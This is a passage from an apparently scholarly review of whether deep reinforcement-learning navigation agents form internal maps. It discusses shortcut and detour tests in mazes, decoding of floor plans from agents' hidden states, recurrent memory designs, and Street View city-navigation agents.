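Two other tests separate these pairs. In a cupboard test, the door on the direct line to the goal opens only into a cupboard the agent has already explored, while another door 3 m further south opens into the goal's room. In a detour test, no new door opens, and the experimenter blocks the last stretch between the northern opening and the goal. On an earlier trip from a different start, the agent had gone through the same opening and reached the goal through a third room.

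| Test | Repeated route | Goal vector | Graph of places | Occupancy map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New door on the direct line | Old route, 16 m | Through the door, 4 m | Old route, 16 m | Through the door, 4 m |
| Cupboard test | Old route, 16 m | Enters the cupboard first | Old route, 16 m | Southern door, 7.2 m |
| Detour test | Stops at the blockage | Feels its way along walls | Through the third room | Through the third room |

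Real memories may mix these types. For example, an agent whose graph stores coordinates for its places could tell that the new door faces the goal.

The predictions also assume that the agent can see the door. A blind agent with an occupancy map would still walk 16 m because its map shows a wall where the door is, so ignoring a new door is weak evidence against a map. A blind agent with only a goal vector would walk east and pass through the door without knowing it was there.

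### New doors for an agent with a position code

Banino and colleagues ran two shortcut tests in 2018 on the agent described earlier, which learned path integration from labels and received the goal's position code once it found the goal. They compared it with two other agents that also had cameras. One received simulated place-cell activity encoding its true position and heading, as well as the position and heading recorded at the goal. The other, called A3C after its training algorithm, received no position code.

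For the first test, the agents trained in small mazes with several rooms and a new layout in every episode. Each time an agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and reappeared at a random spot. The doors also opened or closed at random each time, so the best route kept changing.

The test maze was a simplified version of Tolman's sunburst maze. Five parallel corridors led from the starting area towards the goal, each with a door at the near end. Banino and colleagues left only door 5 open until the agent had reached the goal once. They then opened all five doors for the rest of the episode and returned the agent to the same starting point, facing the same way. They froze the agents' weights, so no agent could learn the maze through further training. The agent with the learned position code usually chose the most direct corridors to the goal, and it scored about twice as much as the others.

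| Agent | Average score, training mazes with changing doors | Average score, sunburst maze |
|---|---|---|
| Learned position code | 284.3 | 124.1 |
| True position as place-cell activity | 90.5 | 60.9 |
| No position code (A3C) | 48.7 | 59.7 |

The second maze, the double E, had a central room with three corridors on either side. The goal was at the bottom left or bottom right. The agents trained in this maze for a billion steps. During training, the corridor on each side with the shortest route to the goal was closed at both ends, so no agent could enter it or see inside. Only one of the other two corridors on each side was open at a time, chosen at random.

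In the test, all the corridors opened after the agent reached the goal once. The agent with the learned position code used the new corridor, while both comparison agents kept taking the longer routes they had learned. The agent with place-cell activity had performed about as well as the learned-code agent during training, so its failure was specific to the new shortcut.

Both tests meet the condition that the route be new, but the goal might have been visible through an open door. The training mazes also had distant buildings that showed direction but not distance. Neither the view of the goal nor the buildings alone can explain the result, because the comparison agents also had cameras and did not take the shortcuts.

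Training had not rewarded the particular shortcuts tested. However, the agents tested in the sunburst maze had trained in mazes where the quickest route to the goal often went through a door that had just opened, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn a general habit of using newly opened doors. The double E maze is stricter in this respect, because its shortest corridor never opened during training.

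### Whether a goal vector is enough

In both mazes, the new door offered a more direct way to the goal, as in the first test of the thought experiment. An agent could have used it by heading for the goal and steering around walls. In the double E maze, even an agent with an occupancy map would have had to guess that the corridor led through, because it had never seen inside the corridor and its map would have shown those cells as unknown.

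Other results from the same study suggest that the agent used a goal vector. Banino and colleagues trained a version of their agent that never received the goal's position code. In an open arena, it scored 123, compared with 289 for the full agent and 112 for A3C. Decoders recovered the distance and direction to the goal more accurately from the LSTM that chose the full agent's movements than from the comparison agents' LSTMs. In multi-room mazes without changing doors, the correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.44 higher for the full agent than for the agent with place-cell activity, and 0.57 higher than for A3C.

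Banino and colleagues plotted the agent's predictions of future reward for an example maze larger than the training mazes and found that they approximated the straight-line distance to the goal. If the agent had based its predictions on a map with walls, they should have changed sharply from one side of a wall to the other, because two spots on opposite sides may be 20 cm apart in a straight line but 3 m apart on foot. This is only one example maze, but the pattern is what one would expect from an agent that mainly tracks the goal's direction and distance.

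The agent with place-cell activity missed the shortcut even though it received the goal's exact position. Each simulated place cell is active mainly near its own centre, so the activity patterns for two distant places hardly overlap and give little indication of the direction between them. Banino and colleagues argue that place cells are therefore poorly suited to calculating vectors over long distances, whereas grid-like codes make this easier. On this account, the agent failed because it could not calculate a vector to the goal, which again suggests that the successful agent used one.

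The researchers similarly describe the behaviour as vector-based navigation combined with a strategy for avoiding barriers. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that Banino attributed the shortcuts to the network's knowledge of the goal's position. The experiments are good evidence that an agent can use a remembered goal to take a route it has never travelled. They do not require it to remember any walls, so the same agent might well enter the cupboard in a cupboard test.

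### Shortcuts learned in one maze

Agents trained in a single maze can also take direct routes to goals they cannot see, but these routes are even weaker evidence of a map. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a test in which a rodent has to find a platform hidden under opaque water. The simulated arena was an open square, and the invisible platform was always in the same corner. The agent started at a random position, facing a random direction. It had twelve sight lines, each giving the colour and distance of the nearest wall along it.

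When each wall had a different colour, almost all agents learned to go straight to the platform. Many of these paths were new because the starting points varied. But the platform never moved, so the weights could store its position relative to the wall colours. With no obstacles to remember, the agents needed only a goal vector worked out from the visible walls.

In the version with four walls of the same colour, the agents could not tell the corners apart, and their best strategy was to check them one by one. About a quarter of their paths still looked direct, because the first corner they tried happened to be the right one. Researchers who count shortcuts therefore need to know how many would occur by chance. Paths can also be misclassified. Liu and Borisyuk used an image-recognition network to sort paths into five types, including direct routes and circling, and its labels matched their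 own about 80% of the time.

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put an invisible goal at the end of a corridor along the top of a square arena. The agent could always take a long route through the corridor's entrance. In some episodes, an opening in the middle of the corridor's wall offered a shortcut. They trained separate groups of agents with different probabilities p that the shortcut would be open, then tested all the agents on 50 episodes with it open and 50 with it closed.

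All groups quickly learned the long route, but their use of the shortcut depended on p, the fraction of training episodes in which it was open. By the end of training, agents used it about half the time when p was 0.1 and nearly every time when p was 0.3 or more. Each agent trained for 6 million steps after it began reaching the goal regularly. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so this period contained at least 30,000 episodes, and with p = 0.1 the shortcut was open in roughly 3,000 or more of them. An agent that could infer from the layout that the opening led to the goal would not have needed thousands of opportunities to learn to use it.

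When the shortcut was closed, a pink wall filled the opening, and all the other walls were white. An agent could therefore learn to take the long route when it saw pink and go through the middle when it did not. Liu and Borisyuk found that the better agents became at using the shortcut, the more their recurrent layer's activity differed between open and closed episodes. The experiment also fails two of the four conditions, since the shortcut was not new to the agents and training had rewarded them for taking it. It shows how shortcut use develops with practice, which was its purpose, but it does not test whether an agent can infer a new route.

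A detour test by Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) also involved further training. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, they trained an agent with a camera to find an invisible reward in a fixed maze. Its memory passed each input along a chain of units, so a brief observation remained available for many steps. Learning the maze took about 350 million frames. The researchers then added walls across the paths to the reward and removed others that had been in the way.

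The agent needed about 50 million more frames to adapt, or at least 6,900 episodes of up to 7,200 frames each. It found the detour mainly through changes to its weights. An agent that kept the layout in its hidden state could have updated it after encountering a new wall and found a detour in the same episode.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent had nevertheless formed a general representation of the map and task, because it adapted to the altered maze in 50 million frames, compared with 350 million to learn the original. General skills, such as steering and using the camera, could explain why a completely new maze also took less time, about 150 million frames. The altered maze took even less time than the new one, which suggests that the weights retained something specific about the old layout. This knowledge is useful, but it does not let an agent plan around a blockage immediately.

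### New mazes change the test

Testing agents in new mazes, as the transplant experiment did with new buildings, rules out the possibility that they rely on a layout stored in their weights. But training in many mazes creates another problem, because an agent can learn general habits that work almost anywhere, such as entering open doors that face the goal.

In their 2018 comparison of known and new mazes, Dhiman and colleagues measured how much finding the goal once helped an agent on its later trips in the same episode. They divided the time the agent took to first reach the goal by the average time of its later trips. If an agent first reaches the goal at step 300 and makes four more visits by step 900, its later trips take 150 steps on average and the ratio is 2. A ratio of about 1 means finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again.

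In a fixed maze where the goal moved between episodes, later trips were generally quicker, but the routes were still longer than necessary. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes had a ratio near 1 both on unseen mazes and on ten of their training mazes. The weights apparently could not hold a useful map of every training maze, and the hidden state did not make up for it.

Training on more mazes did not solve the problem. Average reward rose when Dhiman and colleagues increased the number of training mazes from 10 to 100, but it did not rise further with 500 or 1,000. They suggest that 100 mazes were enough for the agents to learn a good average way of exploring, and that the agents learned little else.

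They also tested the agents trained on 1,000 mazes in two very simple layouts, each with only two paths to the goal. An agent that remembered the layout could have chosen the shorter path once it had found the goal. In one layout, the Square map, the agents set off in the direction they were facing and took the shorter path 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. In the other, the Goal map, their choice did not depend on their initial heading. The agents took the shorter path 42.6% of the time, but this result is imprecise because the standard deviation was 35.1 percentage points.

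These failures do not show that reinforcement learning in general cannot produce a memory for layouts. The agent had no position sensor, so it had to learn path integration or recognise places by sight before it could store a layout. Its training may not have encouraged it to compare routes either, because Dhiman and colleagues generated the mazes with a depth-first search method, which usually produces mazes with only one path between any two points. In such a maze, remembering the layout helps an agent avoid dead ends, but the agent never has a choice between a long route and a short one.

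Later agents did better in new mazes under easier conditions. Jin and Jia's agents took shorter paths over repeated attempts, but they always restarted from the same place, so they could improve by cutting dead ends out of a remembered route. In the hardest version of the 2018 task, the agent reappeared at random places and could not rely on one route.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested shortcuts more directly. They used a transformer, a network that can look back at all its earlier inputs instead of compressing them into one hidden state. The transformer received a record of another agent's exploration of a 5 by 5 grid, in which each square had an arbitrary code of ten numbers. It then received the code of a starting square and had to choose moves towards the reward. In the test grids, the codes and the reward location were new.

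When the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took a shorter one in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a chance policy. Many of these shortcuts went through squares missing from the record. The network could not have memorised the routes during training, because it had never seen the codes. Fang and Rajan conclude that it had learned the grid's geometry.

However, the network was trained to match the best possible move at each step, not to learn from reward, so it was taught directly to take short routes. The connections between squares were also the same in every grid, so the weights could store them. Only the code assigned to each square and the location of the reward changed. The network could add up the moves in the record to work out where the reward lay relative to the start, then head in that direction. An open grid has no walls in the way, so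 a goal vector would have been enough for these shortcuts too.

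## Whether agents with cameras build maps

Most of the agents in the shortcut tests had cameras, and those that found shortcuts could have done so without remembering any walls. An agent with a camera can turn and look to check for a doorway 3 m to its left, while the blind agent has to go there. A sighted agent might therefore navigate well while storing much less of the layout.

### Two scores for one decoder

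Wijmans and colleagues applied their floor-plan decoder to a depth-camera agent from their 2019 work. They could not repeat the transplant experiment with it, because such agents already take nearly perfect routes, which a probe agent could hardly improve. They trained and tested the decoder on buildings from the Gibson collection, the only collection this agent had trained on. As before, the control was an untrained network led along the same paths.

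They scored the floor plans by IoU and by class-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of free cells that the decoder marks as free and the share of blocked cells that it marks as blocked.

| Memory given to the decoder | IoU | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained depth-camera agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network on the same paths | 42.9% | 53.1% |

By IoU, the trained agent's memory is worse than the untrained one. By balanced accuracy, it is better.

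IoU and balanced accuracy can disagree because they score guesses differently. Suppose 40 of a plan's 100 cells are free. A decoder that marks every cell as free has an IoU of 40% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% on free cells and 0% on blocked ones. A second decoder finds 26 of the free cells and wrongly marks 25 of the 60 blocked cells as free. Its IoU is also 40% (26/65), but its balanced accuracy is about 62%.

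Something similar probably happened in the experiment. If one treats the averages as scores for a single large plan, the four figures are consistent only if the decoder with the untrained memory marked blocked cells as free more than twice as often as the other decoder did. Its higher IoU would then reflect a tendency to guess that cells are free. Averages over many plans might not behave exactly this way, and Wijmans and colleagues do not report how many cells were free.

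Balanced accuracy is therefore the better measure, and it suggests that the trained agent's hidden state contains more of the layout than the untrained network's. The amount is small, since guessing without any information would score 50%. The control is also harder to beat than it was for the blind agent, because even a network with random weights retains traces of recent depth images, which show walls directly.

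Wijmans and colleagues call the evidence on whether sighted agents keep a metric map unconvincing either way. They conclude that if such a map exists, it is considerably harder to decode than the blind agent's.

### Why a sighted agent might not need a map

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that strategies such as map-building emerge only when a task has no "trivial" solutions, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on those first. The blind agent had few easy solutions because it could sense so little. A sighted agent can head for the goal and steer around the obstacles it sees, which works in many houses and requires little memory.

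They also point out that a sighted agent might remember places in a sparser form, such as a graph. For example, it might store a junction at (4, 1), a doorway at (7, 3), and a link between them. With these it can find the doorway again, and it can see the walls through its camera when it gets there. But the decoder has to fill in a 96 by 96 grid, and two points and a link contain very little of the information it needs. A poor floor plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no spatial memory of any kind.

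An agent can navigate by sight without any memory in simple surroundings. In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2025) simulated an agent in a square arena with four distinguishable walls and a hidden circular goal. In the basic version, the agent had eight sight lines across a 144° field of view and received only the identity of the wall that each line met. A network with fewer than 300 parameters converted this input into a movement. The network had no hidden state, so each movement depended only on what the agent saw at that step.

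The agents still found the goal reliably, in one of two main ways. Some walked in straight lines and turned sharply when two neighbouring corners fell on particular sight lines at the same time. The places where this happens form arcs across the arena, and the agents followed one arc after another to approach the goal. Others moved in loops that gradually drifted towards it. The looping agents coped better with errors in the viewing angles, but needed 16 sight lines instead of 8 to perform at their best. When Govoni and Romanczuk also gave agents the distance to each wall, some went almost straight to the goal, still without memory.

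The arena and the goal never changed, so the agents never faced an unfamiliar building, and their weights could store where the goal lay relative to the walls. There were also no obstacles on the way to the goal. The experiment used evolutionary search, which tries many slightly different networks and moves towards the successful ones, instead of reinforcement learning. It supports the conjecture to the extent that it confirms that vision can make a map unnecessary, but it cannot show whether an agent with a memory would leave the layout out of that memory.

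A trained visual agent may also organise information in a way that looks nothing like a floor plan. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) examined a network that Zhu and colleagues had trained in 2017 to reach the place shown in a target image. This network has no hidden state either. At each step it condenses the current image and the target image into 512 numbers, which it uses to choose an action.

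If these numbers were arranged like a map, neighbouring positions should produce similar lists. Muryy and colleagues compared the distance between positions in a simulated bathroom with the distance between the corresponding lists, and found a correlation of only 0.09 across all pairs. The correlation rose to 0.67 for pairs with the same target and the same viewing direction. The lists were grouped mainly by target, and within each group by viewing direction. Position had a smaller but still regular effect.

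A decoder could nevertheless recover the agent's coordinates from the 512 numbers, so position can be decoded even from a code in which two views from the same spot may be far apart. Muryy and colleagues also built a code by hand from the angles between pairs of visible landmarks, using pairs whose angle changes little as the camera moves. For this code, the correlation with true distance was 0.99, even though it contains no coordinates. They do not consider the comparison fair, because the inputs were so different and they had designed their code to be geometrically consistent.

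The bathroom was one of the network's training rooms, so its knowledge of the room was in its weights. The analysis is therefore about what a visual network learns to represent from reward, not what an agent remembers about a new building.

### What sighted agents carry in their hidden states

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, studied agents with a 512-unit GRU as recurrent memory and tested their decoders in rooms that had not appeared in training. Some agents performed PointGoal navigation, while others had to find a named kind of object, such as a bowl, without receiving its coordinates.

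The decoders were sets of small decision trees. One task was to predict whether the agent could stand at a spot two, four or six grid steps away in each of twelve directions. This is a coarse test of the layout around the agent and does not require decoding a floor plan.

A person steered through the rooms, exploring them thoroughly and sometimes bumping into things or revisiting places on purpose. Dwivedi and colleagues then ran all the networks, trained and untrained, along these paths. This made the comparison fair and provided enough mistakes to study, but it also means that the hidden states came from paths the agents would not have taken on their own.

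The better of the two object-searching agents found its target in 46% of its own test episodes. Its hidden state contained information about which nearby spots it could reach. Predictions from the hidden state were best for spots straight ahead, where their correlation with the truth was 0.45, and worst for spots behind the agent. Predictions from the untrained networks and from a weaker agent, which succeeded in 12% of episodes, were much poorer.

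This pattern suggests that the hidden state reflects what the agent sees more than what it remembers. An agent has often just crossed the floor behind it, so a map built during the episode should include that floor. However, the same hidden state was also better than the others for telling whether the agent had been at its current location before. A single image cannot show this, so the agent apparently kept some record of its visits. Such a record helps it avoid searching the same place twice, but need not include where the walls are.

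The PointGoal agents were much more successful, reaching their goals in 88% and 93% of episodes. The decoders could predict reachable spots in every direction from these agents' hidden states, but also from those of untrained networks. To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues removed one input at a time. With only the image, the decoders did best on spots in view. With only the distance and direction to the goal, they did best on spots behind the agent. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that a change in distance or direction shows that the agent has just moved, and therefore that the spot it left is free. Much of what looks like a small map around the agent can therefore come from the current image and the agent's last step.

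They also replaced the activity of selected units with its average, so that those units no longer carried information. Doing this to the 50 units most useful for predicting reachable spots had almost no effect on a PointGoal agent's success, but doing it to six units related to the distance to the goal caused a drastic drop. This agent evidently relied on its goal vector. The null result for the 50 units is less conclusive, because the remaining units may have held the same information.

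The blind agent's hidden state revealed collisions with high accuracy, but Dwivedi and colleagues could predict them only poorly from any of the object-searching networks. This is consistent with the conjecture, since an agent that can see a chair has less reason to notice when it has walked into one. But the difference may instead come from a missing sensor, because the object-searching agents received no position readings and would have had to recognise a collision from an image that barely changed.

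Janny and colleagues obtained the most positive result so far for an agent that senses walls at a distance. Their study included 262 episodes with a physical robot. Besides the local floor plans and short-range plans described earlier, they found that the estimates of the robot's value function, the part of the network that predicts future reward, were related to long-term planning, although this finding came from an analysis done after the fact.

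A drop in the value function's estimate when the robot enters a dead end shows that the network predicts a longer journey, but this single number does not specify where the walls are. The decoded floor plans cover only the robot's immediate surroundings. This study, like the one by Dwivedi and colleagues, therefore does not show that an agent with a camera remembers the shape of a room it left a minute earlier.

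### When a map is difficult to store

There is another possible reason for the weak decoding result: the layout may be useful to a sighted agent but difficult for its network to store. The blind agent discovers a wall by touching it. The wall is then practically where the agent stands, and the position sensor already supplies those coordinates. A camera instead shows where a wall is relative to the agent's body. If the agent is at position p with heading θ and sees a wall at v, the wall's position in the frame of the starting point is

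p + R(θ)v.

The agent has to rotate everything it sees in this way before it can combine views from different places. A position sensor gives it p and θ but does not do the calculation.

The landmark experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which ordinary recurrent networks retained labels but not positions, indicates that they do such calculations badly. The update rule helps to explain this. An LSTM computes the new candidate for its inner store as

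g_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b),

where x_t is the current input and W_x, W_h and b are learned weights. The rule adds the contributions of the input and the memory. A rotation requires multiplying them, because the agent's turn determines how the remembered coordinates change. The LSTM's gates do multiply, but each gate only scales one stored number by a factor between 0 and 1. A quarter turn to the left changes (x, y) into (−y, x), which exchanges two numbers and reverses the sign of one. An LSTM can approximate such an operation, but nothing in its design makes it easy.

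Yang and colleagues' Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Unit computes an additional list of factors from the current input, s_t = W_s x_t + b_s, and uses it to multiply the candidate before the final squashing:

g_t = tanh(s_t ⊙ (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b)).

The factors in s_t can be negative or greater than 1. The robot's own motion is part of x_t, so this motion can now directly rescale or reverse combinations of remembered numbers. Another version also changes the gates so that they are less likely to get stuck near 0 or 1.

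Yang and colleagues then trained simulated robots with a forward-facing depth camera to reach distant goals. The table gives success rates over 4,800 episodes in 120 randomly generated environments not used in training. For each memory, they tested the trained network with the highest reward.

| Environment | GRU | LSTM | LSTM with added multiplication | The same with changed gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
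| Stairs | 35.7% | 33.1% | 79.3% | 82.8% |
| Maze | 68.1% | 70.3% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Pits | 66.7% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| Pillars | 73.6% | 78.2% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| All four | 61.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 78.9% |

The overall improvement over the LSTM is 15 percentage points, but about four-fifths of it comes from the stairs, where the robot has to handle height as well as floor layout and the steps hide much of what is behind them. In mazes, which are closest to the floor plans of the earlier experiments, the gain is less than 6 points. With pillars, the added multiplication alone made the result slightly worse. Better spatial memory seems to have helped most where the terrain was hardest to see all at once, and only modestly in mazes.

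The robot with the new memory had a success rate of 78.3%, compared with 60.4% for a robot that used an explicit local map, even though the map-based robot could sense obstacles on all sides and the other had only its forward camera. But the map-based robot kept only about the last 20 m of its path, and in one example it went back and forth in a corridor about 30 m long. The result is therefore evidence against short fixed records rather than against maps in general.

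Other example paths come closer to showing memory for a layout. A robot with an LSTM turned into a pit that it had seen earlier but could no longer see. A robot with the new memory avoided such pits, even when it moved backwards, so its memory must have contained roughly where the pits were relative to its body. The examples are few, and the success rates measure how useful the memory is, not how much of the surroundings it contains.

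Yang and colleagues use the blind-agent study to motivate their work, but wrongly say that its success in decoding spatial information is limited to "binary contact sensing". The blind agent had no contact sensor and had to infer collisions from its position readings. They also say that the effect does not extend to visual inputs, which overstates the mixed result for the depth camera.

Yang and colleagues' account of training resembles the conjecture about trivial solutions. In the landmark experiment, the networks learned to remember labels much sooner than positions. The researchers suspected that a navigation agent might likewise settle on a strategy that uses only the easier kind of memory. To prevent this, they trained two agents side by side and encouraged each to imitate the other's choices, which makes either agent less likely to settle early on a poor strategy. On this view, an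 agent fails to build a map because of the order in which it learns things, and having a camera is only one of the circumstances that affect that order.

### What would test the conjecture

A direct test of the conjecture has to vary only the agents' senses. One could train agents with the same network, buildings, reward and amount of training, but give them depth cameras with a range of 0.5 m, 2 m or 10 m, and leave one agent blind. A decoder would then draw only the parts of the building outside the agent's current view. If sight makes map-building unnecessary, these parts should become harder to decode as the camera's range increases.

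None of the studies above makes this comparison. Wijmans and colleagues' blind and depth-camera agents differed in their training buildings and the visual part of the network, as well as in their senses. Dwivedi and colleagues blanked out the camera image only after training, when the agent had already learned to rely on it. Yang and colleagues changed the memory but not the camera.

Their new memory would, however, help to separate the two explanations for the weak decoding result. If a depth-camera agent with that memory produced a clear floor plan where one with an LSTM did not, the layout was probably hard for the LSTM to store. If the plan remained poor even though the network could easily store one, it is more likely that the agent didn't need it. A harder task could also test this by making the agent rely on the layout. For example, the camera could fail halfway through each episode,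 so that the agent had to find its way back from memory.

The conjecture is plausible, but without such comparisons these experiments leave it untested. Wijmans and colleagues set out to explain why map-free networks succeed, and most of those networks have cameras. An implicit map is a reasonable explanation for the success of an agent that cannot see, but their results do not establish that sighted agents succeed in the same way.

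## Navigating cities from street-level images

Most of the building experiments tested agents in places they had never entered, so any knowledge of the layout had to be in the hidden state. City agents usually train and act in the same streets, so their weights can hold the layout, as they did in the blind agent that trained in a single house. Agents with a camera still need this knowledge, because a goal several kilometres away is out of sight for nearly the whole trip.

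### What a map in the weights would be

A decoder can read a hidden state at any moment, but the weights affect an agent's behaviour only when an input arrives. Suppose an agent at a crossing in London receives an image of the street and the goal of reaching St Paul's Cathedral, and its network outputs a left turn. The weights contain the knowledge that left is the correct turn, but the hidden state need not contain anything about London's other streets. A decoder's failure to reconstruct a street plan from the hidden state would therefore be weak evidence about what the agent knew.

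Researchers have to query the network place by place to examine its weights. They can keep the goal fixed, show the network images from many parts of the city, and record the movement it chooses or the future reward it predicts at each place. These records form a chart of the city for that goal.

At least three kinds of knowledge could produce such a chart. The weights could store a move for each combination of place and goal, which is a large collection of remembered routes. They could link each view to a position, so that the agent can work out the direction of the goal, which amounts to a goal vector, and take whichever street leads that way. Or they could store which streets connect, so that the agent can plan a route and find another when a street is closed. Only this third kind of knowledge would be a map in the sense of a graph of places.

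### A courier in Street View

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on photographs from Google Street View. Each 360° panorama is a node in a graph, linked to neighbouring panoramas about 10 m away. The regions in New York, London and Paris had between 7,000 and 65,500 nodes and were up to 5 km across. The agent saw a 60° section of the panorama, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. It could turn left or right by 22.5° or 67.5°, or move forward if there was a panorama ahead. It received neither the graph nor its own position.

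Starting from a random place, the agent travelled to one goal after another, like a courier. Each time it came within 100 m of its goal, it received a reward and a new goal, until 1,000 steps had passed. The reward was proportional to the length of the shortest route to the goal from the place where the agent had received it, so a detour did not increase the reward.

Mirowski and colleagues described each goal by its nearness to 644 landmarks, which they had chosen by hand. If d_i is the distance in metres from the goal to landmark i, the i-th number in the description is

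g_i = exp(−0.002 d_i) / Σ_k exp(−0.002 d_k).

The number for a landmark 200 m from the goal is about 7.4 times the number for one 1,200 m away, and the numbers for very distant landmarks are practically zero. The description depends only on the goal, so it stays the same as the agent moves.

An untrained agent would almost never reach a goal 3 km away by chance, so the researchers began with goals within 500 m and gradually extended the range to 3.5 km in the smaller New York regions and 5 km in London and Paris. They also gave the agent partial rewards between 200 m and 100 m from the goal, such as half the full amount at 150 m. The agent received these only once per panorama and only while it was getting closer, so it could not collect them by wandering near the goal.

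### Whether the agent had no map

The agent had no map input, mapping component or planner, but map data shaped most of its training. The researchers needed coordinates to describe the goals, the street graph to calculate the rewards, and distances to make the task gradually harder.

The goal description is a kind of coordinate system, because nearby goals have similar descriptions. The agent received neither coordinates nor pictures of the landmarks, so it had to learn from experience which views matched which descriptions.

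The landmarks were not essential. Agents performed slightly worse with an eighth as many, and best when given the goal's latitude and longitude instead. "Without a map" is therefore a fair description of what the agents received, although their goals were specified in a frame of reference that was supplied to them.

The agent also received its previous reward as an input, so in the last 200 m it could have used the early rewards to tell that it was getting closer, even without knowing the streets. Mirowski and colleagues knew that an agent might follow rising rewards instead of using the goal description. This was one reason they preferred to lengthen the trips gradually rather than give early rewards over a larger area.

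### A separate memory for each city

The main agent has two LSTMs. The goal LSTM receives the goal description and the features that a convolutional network extracts from the image. It condenses its output to 64 numbers and passes them to the policy LSTM, which chooses the movement without receiving the goal description. Mirowski and colleagues intended the goal LSTM to learn one city's layout and the policy LSTM to learn general skills, such as how to turn into a street. They add another goal LSTM for each new city.

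Auxiliary losses had already sped up learning in maze agents, and here the goal LSTM was trained to predict which of 16 compass directions the agent was facing, with the true direction as the label. This matters for any claim about a map because knowing where north is makes it much easier for the agent to relate what it sees to the coordinates of its goal. The agent's spatial knowledge therefore did not come from reward alone.

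In Greenwich Village, the agent with two LSTMs earned more reward than a single-LSTM agent that was not trained to predict its heading. When heading prediction was added to its training, the single-LSTM agent performed equally well. The separate memory therefore did not improve performance within one city, but it has the advantage that it can be replaced.

In two other ablations, the agent did poorly without images and also did poorly without a goal description, when it learned to run in circles of increasing size. Its success therefore depended on both the images and the goal description, not merely on an efficient way of searching the streets.

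### Results by city

The number of steps the 2018 agents needed grew linearly with the straight-line distance to the goal, which suggests that they could navigate across the whole region. *The StreetLearn Environment and Dataset* (Mirowski, Banki-Horvath and colleagues, 2019) released the environment for New York and Pittsburgh and reported more detailed results. The standard goal description was latitude and longitude. The table gives the average reward per episode. The upper limit is the reward of an oracle that searches the street graph for the shortest route.

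| Region | Oracle | Agent trained in this region | Share of oracle | One agent trained in five regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street, New York | 809 | 782 | 97% | 745 |
| Union Square, New York | 750 | 721 | 96% | 681 |
| Hudson River, New York | 721 | 615 | 85% | 621 |
| Allegheny, Pittsburgh | 760 | 669 | 88% | 571 |
| CMU, Pittsburgh | 755 | 473 | 63% | 313 |
| South Shore, Pittsburgh | 737 | 1 | 0% | not trained |

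On a regular street grid, an agent can score close to the oracle without knowing the whole street network. If the goal is six blocks north and four blocks east, every route that goes only north or east is ten blocks long, so an agent that knows its position and the direction of its goal can match the oracle by taking any of them.

On this account, scores should be lower where rivers and hills force detours, which fits the results for CMU and South Shore. The Wall Street result fits less well, because that region has irregular intersections but the highest score. It is also the smallest region, with 7,224 panoramas compared with 14,000 to 18,000 in the others, so an agent could learn its streets more thoroughly.

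The complete failure in South Shore probably has more to do with training than with memory. The first goals were within 500 m in a straight line, but a goal that close could be across the river and kilometres away by road, so the agent had no easy trips to start with.

### Goals the agent had never been sent to

To test whether the agent had merely learned a set of routes to each goal, the researchers divided the region into squares and excluded the goals in some squares, a quarter of all possible goals, from training. The agent could still travel through these squares. After a billion training steps, the researchers froze its weights and sent it only to the excluded goals.

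| Agent and width of excluded squares | Reward | Goals missed | Steps to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, about 0.25 km | 567 | 11% | 229 |
| 2018, about 0.5 km | 293 | 20% | 184 |
| 2018, about 1 km | 164 | 38% | 243 |
| 2019, about 0.5 km | 724 | 0% | 126 |
| 2019, about 1 km | 605 | 2% | 164 |

The 2018 agents earned rewards of between 623 and 655 for goals they had trained on, so their performance fell sharply in the larger squares. But the time they needed to cover the first half of the distance did not rise steadily with the size of the squares. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the agents could locate the goal only roughly, well enough to head towards it but not to find it.

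The landmark description may explain the poor results on excluded goals. If a landmark lies in the middle of a large excluded square, its value is rarely high during training, so the network has little chance to learn what a high value means. Latitude and longitude do not have this problem, because an excluded goal's coordinates lie between those of other goals. This probably explains why the 2019 agents did much better, although the 2019 paper does not discuss the difference.

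These results are good evidence that the agent did not learn a separate set of routes for each goal. The network is also small relative to the task. Greenwich Village has 17,227 panoramas, which give about 297 million combinations of place and goal, while the layer sizes in the 2018 paper imply only about 2.5 million weights. The agent must have learned something that applies to many goals. Learning to link views to coordinates would be enough to explain the results, so the tests do not show that it also learned how the streets connect.

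Closing a street would test this more directly. Mirowski and colleagues note that they cannot freely alter the street layout in this environment. Deleting a link from the graph would stop the agent from moving forward, but the photograph would still show an open road. The test would still be useful because, with its weights frozen, the agent could record the closure only in its hidden state.

### What decoders found

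The 2018 paper's only decoding experiment is in its supplement. Mirowski and colleagues trained small networks to read the agent's position, the goal's position and the direction to the goal from the 256 units of the goal LSTM. The decoded positions were noisy, and the decoded direction was off by about 60° on average, compared with 90° for random guesses. The researchers concluded that the LSTM held some of this information, but not as a Cartesian representation, in which positions would be laid out as on a plan.

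The direction is the most informative of the three, since the goal description is an input and the current image may reveal the agent's position. The network has to work out the direction by combining the goal with the agent's position and heading. An error of 60° is large for an agent that travels so efficiently, but the agent may not need the straight-line direction. If the only bridge is to the west, an agent whose goal is to the north should head west, and its hidden state may contain only the direction to the bridge.

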